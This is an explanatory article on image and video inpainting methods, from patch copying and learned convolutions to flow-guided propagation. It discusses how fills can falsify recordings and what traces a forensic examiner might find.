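# Inpainting of images and video, and its use in falsifying footage

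## What inpainting is and what a coherent fill requires

Inpainting fills a chosen region of an image or video with new content that fits what surrounds it. The word comes from the restoration of paintings, where a conservator retouches areas of missing paint so that the picture looks whole again. Film restorers now use software to repair scratches and stains in old footage in the same way. Studios use inpainting to remove the wires that hold up stunt performers, and editors use it to remove logos and watermarks. Removing people from real-world video, the subject of *VIP* (2025), can protect the privacy of bystanders. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review written for the creative industries, also lists dubbing as a use.

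The same operation can falsify a recording. Johnston and Elyan (2019), in *A review of digital video tampering*, describe a traditional division between inter-frame tampering, which removes, inserts or reorders whole frames, and intra-frame tampering, which changes the pixels within frames. Inpainting is intra-frame tampering. They also point out that there is no defined limit at which authentic video becomes tampered video, and that malicious intent is hard to quantify. A restorer and a forger may well use the same program but differ in what they claim about the result.

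### Frames, mask and hole

A video is a sequence of still pictures, or frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Let x stand for the original video. The mask, m, is a second grid of the same size with m = 1 for every pixel to be filled and m = 0 elsewhere. The region where m = 1 is the hole, and the pixels outside it are the known pixels. The finished video y is then

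y = (1 − m)·x + m·fill

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 in the original and 200 in the fill. If it lies outside the hole, the output is 120. If it lies inside, the output is 200, and the 120 has dropped out of the formula altogether, so nobody can get it back by reversing the arithmetic.

The mask usually changes from frame to frame because the object it covers moves. If the frames are stacked in order, the hole forms a solid running through the stack. One early test clip, of a beach umbrella, measured 120 by 340 pixels over 100 frames, or about 4.1 million pixels in total, and the hole took up 422,000 of them.

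Some methods don't follow the formula strictly. A model that redraws the whole frame can shift the known pixels slightly, so *Enhancing Video Inpainting with Aligned Frame Interval Guidance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well its method's output preserves them. *Recoverability-Aware Evaluation of Diffusion Video Inpainting and Object Removal* (Qi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) copies the known pixels back from the input before scoring anything. Ordinary lossy compression also changes every pixel a little, so two files can differ everywhere even if someone filled only one corner. A mask of ones and zeros also describes smoke, glass and hair poorly, because a single pixel there mixes the object with the background behind it. As *BeyondMasks* (2026) observes, a binary mask discards this mixture, including what it showed of the background.

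### Spatial and temporal coherence

A fill is spatially coherent when its texture, edges, light and perspective match its surroundings within a single frame. It is temporally coherent when it stays consistent from frame to frame and follows the scene's motion, without flicker or drift. A fill can have one kind of coherence without the other.

If a person is removed from in front of a brick wall by filling the hole in each frame separately with a good program for still photographs, any single frame may look perfect. But the program draws a slightly different row of bricks each time, so the patch shimmers when the video plays. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Flow-Guided Video Inpainting*, report this kind of jitter when an image method runs on each frame individually, and Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *HL-OutPaint*, report severe flickering when image methods that extend a picture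 beyond its borders run on video. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) describes flicker as regions "individually plausible in each frame but unstable across frames". Its appendix adds that any score computed frame by frame and then averaged cannot, by construction, detect the fault. A person looking through printed stills would miss it too.

Painting the hole flat grey in every frame of fixed-camera footage produces a patch that is perfectly steady but wrong in every still. A soft blur is a less extreme example of the same problem, and it can score well on tests of steadiness. Qi and colleagues warn that one standard test rewards over-smoothing.

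The fill must stay steady relative to the scene. If the camera pans across a brick wall, the bricks in the fill have to move across the screen with the other bricks, and a patch that stays in one place on the screen will look like dirt on the lens. The fill can also change over a long shot even if it matches from each frame to the next. Current video diffusion models (explained below) handle only a short run of frames at once, and Park and colleagues note that stitching these runs together introduces inconsistencies between them.

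*Space-Time Completion of Video* (Wexler, Shechtman and Irani, 2007) shows how much the time dimension contributes by filling the same hole in two ways. In the original clip, one woman stands waving her hands while another hops past behind her. Wexler and colleagues cut out the waving woman. Filling each frame as a separate image failed to produce a hopping woman in any reasonable form, even though the program could borrow material from every frame of the clip. Filling in space and time together produced a continuous, natural hop. However, the restored woman's arms were at slightly different angles from the originals, because that exact pose appeared nowhere else in the clip and the method used a similar one from a different moment. Wexler and colleagues call the result an "equally likely completion". A fill can therefore satisfy both requirements and still show something that did not happen.

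### Methods before neural networks

Under the rules of painting conservation, retouching should be documented, reversible, and detectable by another conservator on examination. Digital inpainting adopted the conservators' technique without these rules.

Marcelo Bertalmío and colleagues brought the term into computing in 2000, with a method that imitates the way a restorer extends the surrounding lines into a gap. The program follows contours of equal brightness up to the edge of the hole and continues them inward, a little at a time, with equations that resemble those for the flow of heat. This works convincingly on scratches, speckles and overlaid text. On a large hole the spreading leaves a visible blur. (The older literature calls this process diffusion. It has nothing to do with the diffusion models described below.)

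Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama (2004), in *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting*, avoided the blur by copying pixels from elsewhere in the picture. Their program works on one small square patch at a time, 9 by 9 pixels by default, centred on the edge of the hole. It searches the known part of the picture for the most similar patch, comparing only the pixels that already have a value, and copies the missing pixels from there. It repeats this until the hole is filled.

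The order matters a great deal. Filling in rings from the outside in, like peeling an onion, bent a straight horizontal boundary into a curve. Criminisi and colleagues therefore give each patch a priority

P(p) = C(p)·D(p)

and always fill the highest one next. D(p) is large where a strong edge in the picture runs squarely into the hole, so that walls and horizons get continued early. C(p) is the average confidence of the pixels in the patch, where known pixels start at 1 and empty ones at 0. A patch centred on the outermost row of a straight-sided hole has 36 of its 81 pixels outside, which gives a confidence of 36/81, or about 0.44. The pixels copied into it inherit that 0.44, the next patches inward build on them, and the values sink towards the middle.

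In the paper's best-known example, the program removes a person who covers about 19% of a photograph and continues a fountain, water, grass and rock through the gap. The paper says the algorithm "effectively hallucinates" colours that look reasonable to the eye. The algorithm's confidence values reflect this guesswork, falling toward the middle of a large hole because the fill there is based on earlier guesses.

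Wexler and colleagues carried patch copying into video. Their patches are small blocks, 5 by 5 pixels over 5 frames, so every pixel in the hole lies in 125 overlapping blocks. The method looks for the fill that maximizes

Coherence = ∏ₚ max_q sim(Wₚ, V_q)

where Wₚ is the block around point p of the finished video, V_q is a block from the untouched part, and sim measures how alike the two are. In words, every block of the result should closely resemble some block of real footage, and the overlapping blocks must agree on each pixel they share. Criminisi's program fixes each pixel once and lives with any mistake. This one revises the whole hole repeatedly, starting from a shrunken copy of the video. It also compares motion as well as colour, because the eye forgives a slightly wrong texture more readily than a jerk.

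The method was slow, and each full-size pass on the umbrella clip took roughly an hour on a desktop computer of the time. Xu and colleagues report that a later method of the same family, by Huang and colleagues, still needed about three hours for 90 frames. The earlier method nonetheless reached ordinary users through the Content Aware Fill feature of Adobe Photoshop CS5, according to the project page *Space-Time Video Completion* (2010), by Wexler, Shechtman and Irani.

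One application in the 2007 paper, under the heading of modifying a visual story, alters a video of a woman scratching her ear so that she no longer does. The method fills the hole with footage of her from other moments, without using a neural network. This would be a harmless correction in a feature film, but in a recording of an interview or an arrest it would change the record of what a person did.

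### Optical flow, trained networks and diffusion models

Optical flow is a map of how far each pixel in one frame moves by the next. If the flow at position p is (5, 0), whatever was at p has moved five pixels to the right. Adding up these movements over many frames tracks a point through the shot, but small errors add up too. Programs estimate flow from patterns of brightness, so it records apparent motion. A blank wall has little pattern to match, and a moving shadow produces flow even when the surface under it is still. The background inside a hole can't be tracked, so the program has to infer its motion from the surroundings. Xu and colleagues argue that this is much easier than inferring the pixels themselves, because motion varies more smoothly than colour. Copying pixels from other frames along the flow is called propagation.

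A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train one for inpainting, a developer takes intact pictures, hides part of each, lets the network predict the hidden part, and compares the prediction with the original. A typical measure of error is

L = Σ m·|prediction − original| / Σ m

which is the average error per hidden pixel. The training procedure nudges the adjustable numbers so that L falls, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Xu and colleagues, whose network predicts missing flow by this rule, made their examples by laying randomly shaped, moving masks over ordinary video. Xie and colleagues trained one component on 820,000 masked image pairs, with 40 to 70% of the picture hidden. What comes out of this is a good sense of what usually belongs in such a gap. If the corridors in the training pictures mostly have bare walls,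 the network will tend to put a bare wall behind a removed person, whether or not a fire extinguisher hung there. Training also depends on having the answer. When Xu and colleagues turned to removing real objects, they had no picture of what lay behind them, and had to ask viewers to judge the results.

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into an image or video by removing noise in steps. In training, the developer mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions,

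x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

and a network learns to estimate the clean picture from the mixture. To generate, the program starts at σ = 1, which is pure noise, and works down to σ = 0, cleaning a little at each step. For inpainting, the network also receives the mask and the known pixels at every step, so the picture that emerges has to fit them. Most such models do this on a compressed version of the video and expand the result at the end. The two fastest and slowest settings that Qi and colleagues report for the models they ran were 12 and 50 steps. Because the start is random, a second run gives a second fill. Some editing tools make a feature of this and offer several results for one large hole, a technique that *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* lists as pluralistic inpainting.

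### Recoverable and unrecoverable content

Offering a choice of fills makes sense only where the footage doesn't determine what belongs in the gap, and often it does. A basic difficulty of object removal, according to *TripleFlow* (2026), is that the required background is unique and must match what the surrounding frames show. Hidden background is recoverable if it is visible in another frame of the same shot. If no frame shows it, it is unrecoverable and any fill is invented. Wexler and colleagues already made this distinction in 2007. Qi and colleagues measure it by tracking each hidden point through the shot and counting the frames to the nearest one that shows it. If no frame shows the point, they write, the fill "only needs to be plausible" and steady.

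If a person 60 pixels wide walks across a fixed camera's view at 5 pixels a frame, they hide any given spot on the wall for 60/5 = 12 frames. If those are frames 101 to 112, the spot is visible in frames 100 and 113. Frame 106 is 6 frames after the first of these, and frame 107 is 6 frames before the second, so every hidden frame is within 6 frames of one that shows the true background. At 25 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second.

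If the person stops for 100 frames on the way, some spots stay hidden for 112 frames. Other frames still show those spots, but the nearest can be 56 frames away. If the recording begins with the person already in place, only later frames can help, and the distance can reach 12 frames even for a steady walker. If the person stands still throughout, no frame shows the wall behind them, so none of the hole can be recovered. A moving camera might have recorded part of that wall from another angle.

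How much of a hole is unrecoverable therefore depends on the footage. In the videos Xu and colleagues used, which mostly showed things in motion, a clip with 12% of its area missing usually had about 1% that their method could not trace to any other frame. In security camera footage of someone waiting by a door, most of the hole could be untraceable.

The term can mislead, because another frame can only show the same place at a different moment. Copying a wall from a quarter of a second earlier is safe because walls don't move. But if two people behind the walker exchanged something small during those 12 frames, the frames before and after may not show the exchange, and the restored view will then show a calm scene that no camera recorded. The angle of the hopping woman's arms was lost in the same way.

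The distinction determines what an examiner can establish from a disputed recording alone. Suppose someone has removed the walking person. The examiner can compare a suspect region with the same part of the scene a few frames earlier and later. If a poster hangs on the wall in frame 100 and is missing in frame 106, the change needs explaining. But if the wall matches perfectly, a person may still have walked in front of it, because a good removal leaves a faithful copy of the background.

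With the standing person removed, there is nothing in the recording to compare the fill with. The examiner needs footage from a second camera, a photograph of the same wall or the original file, or else has to look for traces that the filling process left in the pixels. The lack of a second view is not suspicious in itself, because untouched footage also contains many things that appear in only one stretch of it. Qi and colleagues could label each hidden pixel only because they had the clean video, which an examiner of a disputed recording usually lacks.

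## Filling holes of any shape with learned filters

The traces that a fill leaves in an image depend partly on how the program treats the missing pixels. Neural networks for images commonly use convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, the program multiplies every pixel under the grid by the matching weight and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, which stay the same at every position. A network stacks many layers of filters, each working on the output of the one before.

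### Partial convolution

An ordinary filter works well on a complete photograph, but a picture with a hole still needs a number at each empty position, often zero or a mid-grey, and the filter treats that placeholder as part of the scene. For example, on a plain wall of brightness 180, a 3×3 filter that averages the nine pixels under it should return 180. If five of those pixels are in the hole and are filled with 0, it returns (4 × 180)/9 = 80, as if the wall grew darker towards the hole. A grey placeholder of 127.5 gives about 151, which is closer but still wrong, and the error passes to every later layer.

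In *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions*, Liu, Reda and colleagues (2018) attribute a lack of texture in the fill, abrupt changes of colour and false edges around the hole to these placeholders. Irregular holes make the problem worse. A 3×3 window can mix known and empty pixels in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but a large rectangular hole produces only 26 of them, so a network trained only on such holes has no training on the other 486.

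Partial convolution leaves the empty pixels out of the sum and scales up what remains. Let v = 1 − m, so that v = 1 for a known pixel. For a 3×3 window,

output = (Σ W·X·v) × 9/Σv + b

where X holds the pixel values, W the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. If the window contains no known pixel, the output is 0. In the example Σv = 4, so the factor is 9/4, and 80 × 9/4 = 180, the true brightness of the wall. Any other placeholder would give the same answer.

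The correction is exact for an averaging filter on a plain surface but can be very inaccurate for other filters. A filter that finds vertical edges subtracts the left column of the window from the right one, so it should return 0 on a plain wall. If the right column is empty, the filter has nothing to subtract the left column from, and multiplying by 9/4 enlarges the error.

After each layer, the program updates the mask to mark as known every position whose window held at least one known pixel. A 3×3 layer therefore shrinks the hole by about one pixel on every side. Each of the network's first eight layers also halves the size of the picture, from 512 pixels across to 2, and the hole has usually closed before the network starts enlarging the picture back to full size.

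Liu, Reda and colleagues trained their network on holes shaped like the regions that come into or go out of view between two consecutive video frames. Partial convolution lowered the average pixel error by only 3 to 7% compared with an otherwise identical network that used ordinary convolutions. The improvement in appearance was larger than that figure suggests, probably because seams are noticeable even though they cover few pixels. Patch copying still had the lowest error for the smallest holes. Partial convolution failed on sparse structures such as the bars of a door, and it did poorly on the largest holes.

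### Gated convolution

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Free-Form Image Inpainting with Gated Convolution*, replaced the fixed rule with a learned one. Each layer runs two sets of filters over the same input. One computes features and the other computes a gate:

output = φ(features) × σ(gate)

Here φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A gate value of 3 lets through 95% of the feature, a value of 0 lets through half, and a value of −3 lets through 5%.

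Under the fixed rule, a position whose window held one known pixel counts afterwards as fully known, just like a position with nine. A learned gate can give the position with one known pixel less weight. The fixed mask also fills up with ones in the deeper layers, which then have no record of where the hole was. Yu and colleagues found that some learned gates still marked the hole deep in the network. Every channel (each filter's output) can have its own gate, and some gates came to separate foreground from background although nobody had labelled either. Gates can also handle a sketch that a user draws inside the hole, which is neither a known pixel nor an empty one. However, they give a weaker guarantee than the fixed rule, because the feature filters still run over the empty pixels and only training teaches the network to suppress the result.

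Yu and colleagues measured an average pixel error of 9.1% on free-form holes with gated convolution and 10.4% with partial convolution in the same framework. Two earlier networks with ordinary convolutions, built mainly for rectangles, had errors of 9.3% and 8.6% on rectangular holes but 21.6% and 17.2% on free-form ones. The team also asked 104 people to rate naturalness from 1 to 10. Gated fills averaged 7.72 and partial ones 7.07, well below the 9.89 for untouched photographs. The partial convolution fills showed faint patches of the wrong colour, easiest to see in an even area such as sky, and failed where one hole covered both sky and ground.

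### Training against a patch discriminator

Blur comes partly from the training target, so better filters alone don't remove it. Suppose a removed person hid a door frame that was equally likely to be black (0) or white (255). Guessing either gives an average squared error of (0² + 255²)/2, or about 32,500. Guessing mid-grey gives 127.5², or about 16,300. Training on squared error therefore favours grey, even though the frame was certainly not grey. *Context Encoders* (2016), an early paper on inpainting with neural networks, describes this averaging and counters it with adversarial training, which tends to make the network choose one possibility.

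Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator D, which gives high scores to real pictures and low scores to filled ones. The two networks train in turn. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, the losses are

discriminator: max(0, 1 − D(real)) + max(0, 1 + D(filled))

filling network: −D(filled)

so the filling network improves its own loss by raising the score of its fills. The ordinary pixel error stays in the total with equal weight.

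*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced a discriminator that scores small square patches and averages the results. Pixel error already gets the broad colours right, so the discriminator only needs to enforce fine detail. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) uses overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels. Scoring by patch assumes that pixels more than a patch apart are independent, so a brick wall could pass in every patch even if the rows on the left don't line up with those on the right. Yu and colleagues kept the grid of scores, which suits holes that can appear anywhere, but made their discriminator deep enough for each score to depend on the whole picture.

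With this training, the network draws either the black frame or the white one sharply, so sharp detail in a fill is not evidence that the detail is correct.

### LaMa and the whole picture

At the center of a hole 101 pixels wide, the nearest known pixel is 51 pixels away. A 3×3 filter reaches one pixel in each direction, so information from outside the hole needs 51 layers to get there. Shrinking the picture inside the network reduces the number of layers needed, but many layers still process only empty pixels. *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) introduced LaMa (large mask inpainting), a system that avoids this delay.

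LaMa's layers split their channels into two branches. The local branch uses ordinary convolutions. The global branch applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves. For one row of N pixels with values f(x),

F(k) = Σₓ f(x)·e^(−2πikx/N)

where F(k) measures the strength and position of the wave that repeats k times across the row. The sum runs over every pixel. The layer then filters these wave values, transforms them back into a picture, and merges the two branches. Changing a single F(k) changes every pixel in the row, so even the first layers can carry information across the entire picture.

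This suits repeating structures. If a fence has a slat every 20 pixels in a picture 400 pixels wide, its spacing shows up at k = 20, and strengthening that one wave continues the slats through the hole. On wide holes, LaMa scored 2.21 on FID, a measure of the difference between filled and real pictures (lower is better), against 3.51 for a larger version with ordinary convolutions. On narrow holes, the ordinary version was slightly better, at 0.60 against 0.63. Switching to wide practice holes also improved the ordinary version's score on wide holes from 5.41 to 3.51.

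LaMa usually does poorly with strong perspective. The slats of a fence that runs away from the camera look closer together with distance, so no single wave describes them. In large unbroken holes, LaMa's fill turns smooth and faded, according to *Keys to Better Image Inpainting* (2022). *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (2022) tested LaMa on 2,000 man-made and 2,000 natural scenes, and used another network to mark the visible faults. Faults were more likely in larger holes, and buildings and rooms came out worse than fields and beaches.

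Patch copying fails differently. In one example from Yu and colleagues, Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill put half of a neighbouring face where a person had been. *Inpainting at Modern Camera Resolution by Guided PatchMatch with Auto-Curation* (2022) reports cases where its patch-copying method duplicated conspicuous red and yellow objects inside the fill. The method also could not complete a Ferris wheel because the photograph had no suitable piece to copy. LaMa generated a plausible structure for the wheel but smoothed away the texture of the water. An examiner might therefore look for duplicated objects in a copied fill and missing grain or ripples in a LaMa fill.

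### From single frames to video

All of these networks fill one picture at a time, and running them on each frame of a video causes flicker. Even when little happens in a video, its frames always differ slightly because the camera moves, the light shifts, and sensor noise changes. Where two fills suit the surroundings almost equally well, a small difference can make the network switch from one to the other. *Internal Video Inpainting by Implicit Long-range Propagation* (2021) reports inconsistent fills after even a small rotation of the surroundings. The flicker was severe where the same background stayed hidden for many frames in a row, which is also where the content can't be recovered.

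One way to reduce flicker is to smooth the result afterwards. *Onion-Peel Networks for Deep Video Completion* (2019) fills frame by frame, then runs a second network that balances each frame against the previous one. *Deep Video Inpainting* (2019) instead feeds earlier results back into the filling network. It measured the remaining flicker on clips with exactly known motion, by moving each frame along the optical flow and comparing it with the next. The feedback cut the network's error by a factor of ten. An image network that worked on each frame separately had the largest error of the methods compared.

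*Free-form Video Inpainting with 3D Gated Convolution and Temporal PatchGAN* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses 3D filters, which cover neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. A 3×3×3 filter combines 27 values, where a 3×3 filter combines nine. The gates work as before, with one for each channel at every point in space and time. The discriminator also uses 3D filters, each spanning three frames, and scores patches of video, so it can give a low score to a texture that looks real in each frame but jumps between frames.

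For training, Chang and colleagues generated 28,000 videos of moving masks that cover up to 70% of the frame. Some masks are thin curves, some are thick, rounded shapes like objects, and others are bounding boxes. The strokes drift and change shape over time. The main test used 100 low-resolution YouTube clips with curve-like and object-like masks. The comparison included the patch-copying method of Huang and colleagues, an image network called EdgeConnect that fills each frame separately, and CombCN, an earlier network with 3D convolutions trained on pixel error alone. The table gives the results for object-like masks. LPIPS compares the fill with the original using features from a trained network, and FID here compares the statistics of filled and real video. Lower scores are better throughout.

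| Method | Squared error | LPIPS | FID | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's patch copying (successful clips only) | 0.0110 | 0.2001 | 1.287 | wrong patches |
| EdgeConnect, frame by frame | 0.0079 | 0.1420 | 1.083 | flicker |
| CombCN | 0.0049 | 0.2054 | 1.091 | blur |
| Chang and colleagues | 0.0056 | 0.1078 | 0.905 | unnatural fill in thick holes |

CombCN had the lowest squared error but the worst LPIPS, as one would expect from the example of the grey door frame. For video, the time dimension mattered more than the careful treatment of empty pixels. When Chang and colleagues removed one component at a time, LPIPS on a test with object-like masks rose from 0.121 to 0.177 without 3D filters, to 0.172 without the video discriminator, and to only 0.132 without gates. They add that extra channels could nearly make up for the missing gates.

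In a study with 150 participants, viewers saw a filled clip beside the original and chose the more realistic one. For curve-like masks, they chose the fill in about 23% of cases. If viewers chose the original whenever they saw a difference and guessed otherwise, they saw no difference in about 46% of cases, since half their guesses would favor the original. Chang and colleagues put this figure at 23% because they count only the cases where viewers chose the fill. Thin curves are the easy case, though, since every hidden pixel lies close to a known one. The model does worst on thick holes, such as the one left by removing a person.

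Chang and colleagues also show the model restoring a face that the mask mostly covers. Patch copying cannot do this when the clip contains no similar face. The network fills in the missing features using what it learned from other people's faces, so a face restored this way in a disputed recording would be poor evidence of who was there.

### Attention across space and time

3D filters cover only a few frames at a time, but the background behind a slow walker may reappear much later. *Learning Joint Spatial-Temporal Transformations for Video Inpainting* (Zeng, Fu and Chao, 2020) used attention, which compares distant parts of the input directly. Its network, STTN, takes a run of neighbouring frames and a regular sample of distant ones, and fills the holes in all of them at once.

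STTN cuts each frame's features into patches and computes three lists of numbers for each patch: a query q, a key k and a value v. The similarity between patch i and patch j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the lists. The program turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1,

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ)

and fills patch i with the weighted sum of the values. Only visible patches count, and hidden ones get a weight of zero. If two visible patches have similarities of 4 and 0, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the fill is nearly a copy of the first. If the similarities are equal, the fill is an even mixture. STTN does this with patches of four sizes, from the whole frame, which suits a still background, down to about a twelfth of its width, which suits moving objects.

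A mixture of patches that don't line up looks smeared. Zeng and colleagues show a failure in which a large mask covers a dancing woman, and the network fills the hole with blur and breaks the flow of her movement. They suggest that matching flat patches misses the short-term continuity of fast motion. They also warn that sampled stills can look less blurry than the video, where the faults in motion are stronger.

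STTN's patches did not overlap, which caused blurry edges and mismatches between neighbours. *FuseFormer* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses overlapping patches of 7 by 7 points that start every 3 points, so each point away from the border lies in four to nine patches. The program adds up the overlapping values and, inside the network's layers, divides by the number of patches at each point, much as partial convolution rescales by the number of known pixels. On the DAVIS test videos, FuseFormer scored 32.54 decibels and STTN 30.67 on PSNR, a measure that rises as pixel error falls. The difference corresponds to roughly a third less squared error.

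Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy with holes that stay in one place on the screen while the scene moves behind them, so much of the hidden content appears in other frames. High scores on this test are little evidence of how well a method can remove a person who stands still in front of a fixed camera. Like Xu and colleagues, they relied on viewers to judge the removal of real moving objects, asking 28 volunteers to rank the results.

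Newer methods have mostly replaced these networks. Methods such as ProPainter combined attention with optical flow, and diffusion models then took over much of the work. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, write that diffusion models and video transformers "now dominate video object removal", and that the older methods often lose texture or flicker when the mask is large. Some older designs are still used because they are faster. Van Holland, Zingsheim and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Inpainting for Real-Time 3D Streaming in Sparse Multi-Camera Setups*, built on FuseFormer's encoder because diffusion models require too much computation for live video. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) chose LaMa for a task that needs about 1,000 filled pictures at a time, though it acknowledges that newer models produce better ones. A recent file can therefore still contain the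 faults of an older method. A copy sealed since 2020 can only contain fills made with methods that existed by then.

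## Copying hidden background from other frames along the motion

Attention blurs detail when the patches it mixes don't line up. If another frame shows the hidden background clearly, a program can avoid this by copying the matching spot from that frame. Flow-guided inpainting does this by first estimating the optical flow between frames and working out new flow for the hole. It then tests each link from one frame to the next, copies colours along the links that pass, generates whatever is still missing, and blends the seams.

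### Estimating and completing the flow

The program computes flow in both directions between neighboring frames. Someone who wants to remove an object still has the original frames, so the flow estimator can run with the object in place. The program then has to discard the flow inside the hole, because it describes the object's motion.

In the earlier example, the walker crosses a fixed camera's view at 5 pixels a frame, and the wall behind has a true flow of zero. If the program kept the walker's flow, a point in the hole would link to a point 5 pixels further right in the next frame, which is the same spot on the walker's coat. Every later link would also land on the coat, so the chain would never reach the wall. With the wall's flow, the chain stays at the same position on the screen and reaches the wall as soon as the walker has moved past that position.

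Flow estimates just outside the hole may also be unreliable. *Flow-edge Guided Video Completion* (2020) reports that the missing region affects flow slightly beyond the mask, so its system, which later papers call FGVC, widens the mask by 15 pixels for this step. Damaged film is harder to handle because no intact original exists. Kang, Oh and Kim (2022) show in *Error Compensation Framework for Flow-Guided Video Inpainting* that in such footage the blank region itself disturbs the estimated motion around it.

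The next step, flow completion, estimates the background's motion inside the hole from its surroundings. The simplest method spreads the known values smoothly inward. This works in front of a flat background, but not where the hole cuts across the boundary between two motions. Suppose a logo covers part of the edge of a car that moves at 8 pixels a frame past a still road. A smooth fill from 8 to 0 includes values such as 4, although nothing in the scene moves at that speed. Pixels near the edge are then filled with colours from the wrong place, which makes the car's outline ragged.

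Xu and colleagues, whose system later papers call DFVI, trained three networks that refine the flow in turn, at half size, two-thirds size and full size. The first takes 11 consecutive flow maps and completes the middle one. Because most flow is smooth, ordinary training gives too little weight to motion boundaries, so Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to the half of the pixels with the largest errors. In a test with the first network alone, PSNR rose from 24.43 to 26.15 decibels.

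FGVC draws the boundaries first. An edge detector marks where the known flow changes abruptly, and a network continues those lines through the hole. The program then looks for the flow F that minimizes

Σ ( |ΔₓF|² + |Δ_yF|² )

where Δₓ and Δ_y are the differences between a pixel's flow and that of its horizontal and vertical neighbours. The sum leaves out pixels on an edge, and the known flow stays fixed. In the car example, the solution stays near 8 on one side of the line and near 0 on the other.

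### The forward-backward check

Even careful flow is wrong in places, and some points have no counterpart in the next frame because something has moved in front of them. To catch both problems, the program follows each link forward and then back, and measures how far it ends up from where it started. Let F be the flow from frame t to frame t+1, and B the flow from t+1 to t. For a pixel p in frame t,

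e(p) = ‖F(p) + B(p + F(p))‖²

If both flows are exact and nothing blocks the view, the two movements cancel and e is 0. *ProPainter* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) accepts a link only if e is below 5. Since e is a squared distance, the return trip must miss by less than √5, or about 2.2 pixels.

For example, a forward flow of (5, 0) takes p = (100, 60) to (105, 60). If the backward flow there is (−4.8, 0.1), the two flows add up to (0.2, 0.1), so e = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 and the link passes.

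Suppose that in the next frame a second pedestrian covers the true counterpart of p, and the backward flow at (105, 60) is that pedestrian's motion, (−1, 0). The return trip ends at (104, 60), 4 pixels from the start, so e = 16 and the program rejects the link. Without the test, it could have copied the pedestrian's sleeve onto the wall.

The choice of threshold matters. Xu and colleagues accept any return within 5 pixels, so the link to the sleeve would pass in DFVI. In *Bridging Stereo Matching and Optical Flow via Spatiotemporal Correspondence* (2019), which uses the check to find hidden regions while training a flow network, the tolerance grows with the motion:

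e(p) < 0.01·(|F|² + |B|²) + 0.5

For the sleeve the limit is 0.01 × (25 + 1) + 0.5 = 0.76, and the link fails by a wide margin. For an object that moves 50 pixels each way the limit is 50.5, which allows a miss of about 7 pixels.

The check can also miss errors, because both flows are guesses inside the hole. If both overstate the motion by the same amount, say (5.2, 0) forward and (−5.2, 0) back, the trip returns exactly to its start and e is 0, although the link is off by 0.2 pixels. Kang and colleagues found misaligned pixels in results from DFVI and FGVC even though both systems run the check.

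### Copying, inventing and blending

ProPainter copies a colour into a pixel in the hole when the link passes the check and the pixel at the other end of the link is known. It then marks the filled pixel as known, so that the next frame in line can copy from it.

Passing colours along like this can blur them, because flow rarely lands exactly on a pixel and averaging the nearest pixels at every hop loses some sharpness. A hard edge with brightness 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 becomes 0, 0, 127.5, 255, 255 after a shift of half a pixel, and 0, 64, 191, 255 after another. FGVC instead follows the links to a known pixel and fetches the colour once.

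The chains in both directions often reach a known pixel. Xu and colleagues then average the two colours, giving the nearer one more weight. In the walker example, a spot on the wall is hidden in frames 101 to 112. For frame 103, one source lies 3 frames back and the other 10 frames ahead. If the weights are inversely proportional to those distances, the earlier source counts for 77% of the result and the later one for 23%.

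When some pixels have no usable link, both DFVI and FGVC pick one frame, fill its remaining gaps with an image inpainting network, and let other frames copy the result as if it were known footage. They repeat this until no gap remains, which took DFVI 1.1 rounds on average and FGVC about five. Inventing the content once avoids flicker, but the invented patch then follows the scene's motion just as one copied from real footage would, so a steady fill is not evidence that the camera recorded its content.

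The last step deals with colour. A camera adjusts its exposure and white balance during a shot, and the light itself changes, so the same wall can have different pixel values a second later. Suppose the picture has brightened by 10 since the source frame. Along one row, the source frame has the values 110, 112, 115 and 118. In the current frame, the outer two pixels are known, at 120 and 128, and the middle two are missing. Plain copying gives

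120, 112, 115, 128

with a visible step at each end. FGVC copies the differences between neighbouring pixels, here +2, +3 and +3, and solves for the values that fit them best while the known pixels stay fixed:

120, 122, 125, 128

The fill has no visible seams. An examiner who searched the other frames for identical pixel values would miss it, but the differences between neighboring pixels would still match those in its source.

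### Small errors in long chains

Suppose a trace of the walker's motion has leaked into the completed flow, so that the still wall appears to move right at 0.2 pixels per frame. The backward flow has the matching error, so every link passes the check with e = 0.

The spot hidden in frame 106 was last visible 6 frames earlier, in frame 100. The chain ends 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 pixels too far left in that frame, so the copied wall appears 1.2 pixels too far right. The spot is next visible 7 frames after frame 106, and the same error puts the copy from that frame 1.4 pixels too far left. A program that averages the two copies, which are 2.6 pixels apart, blurs the mortar between the bricks.

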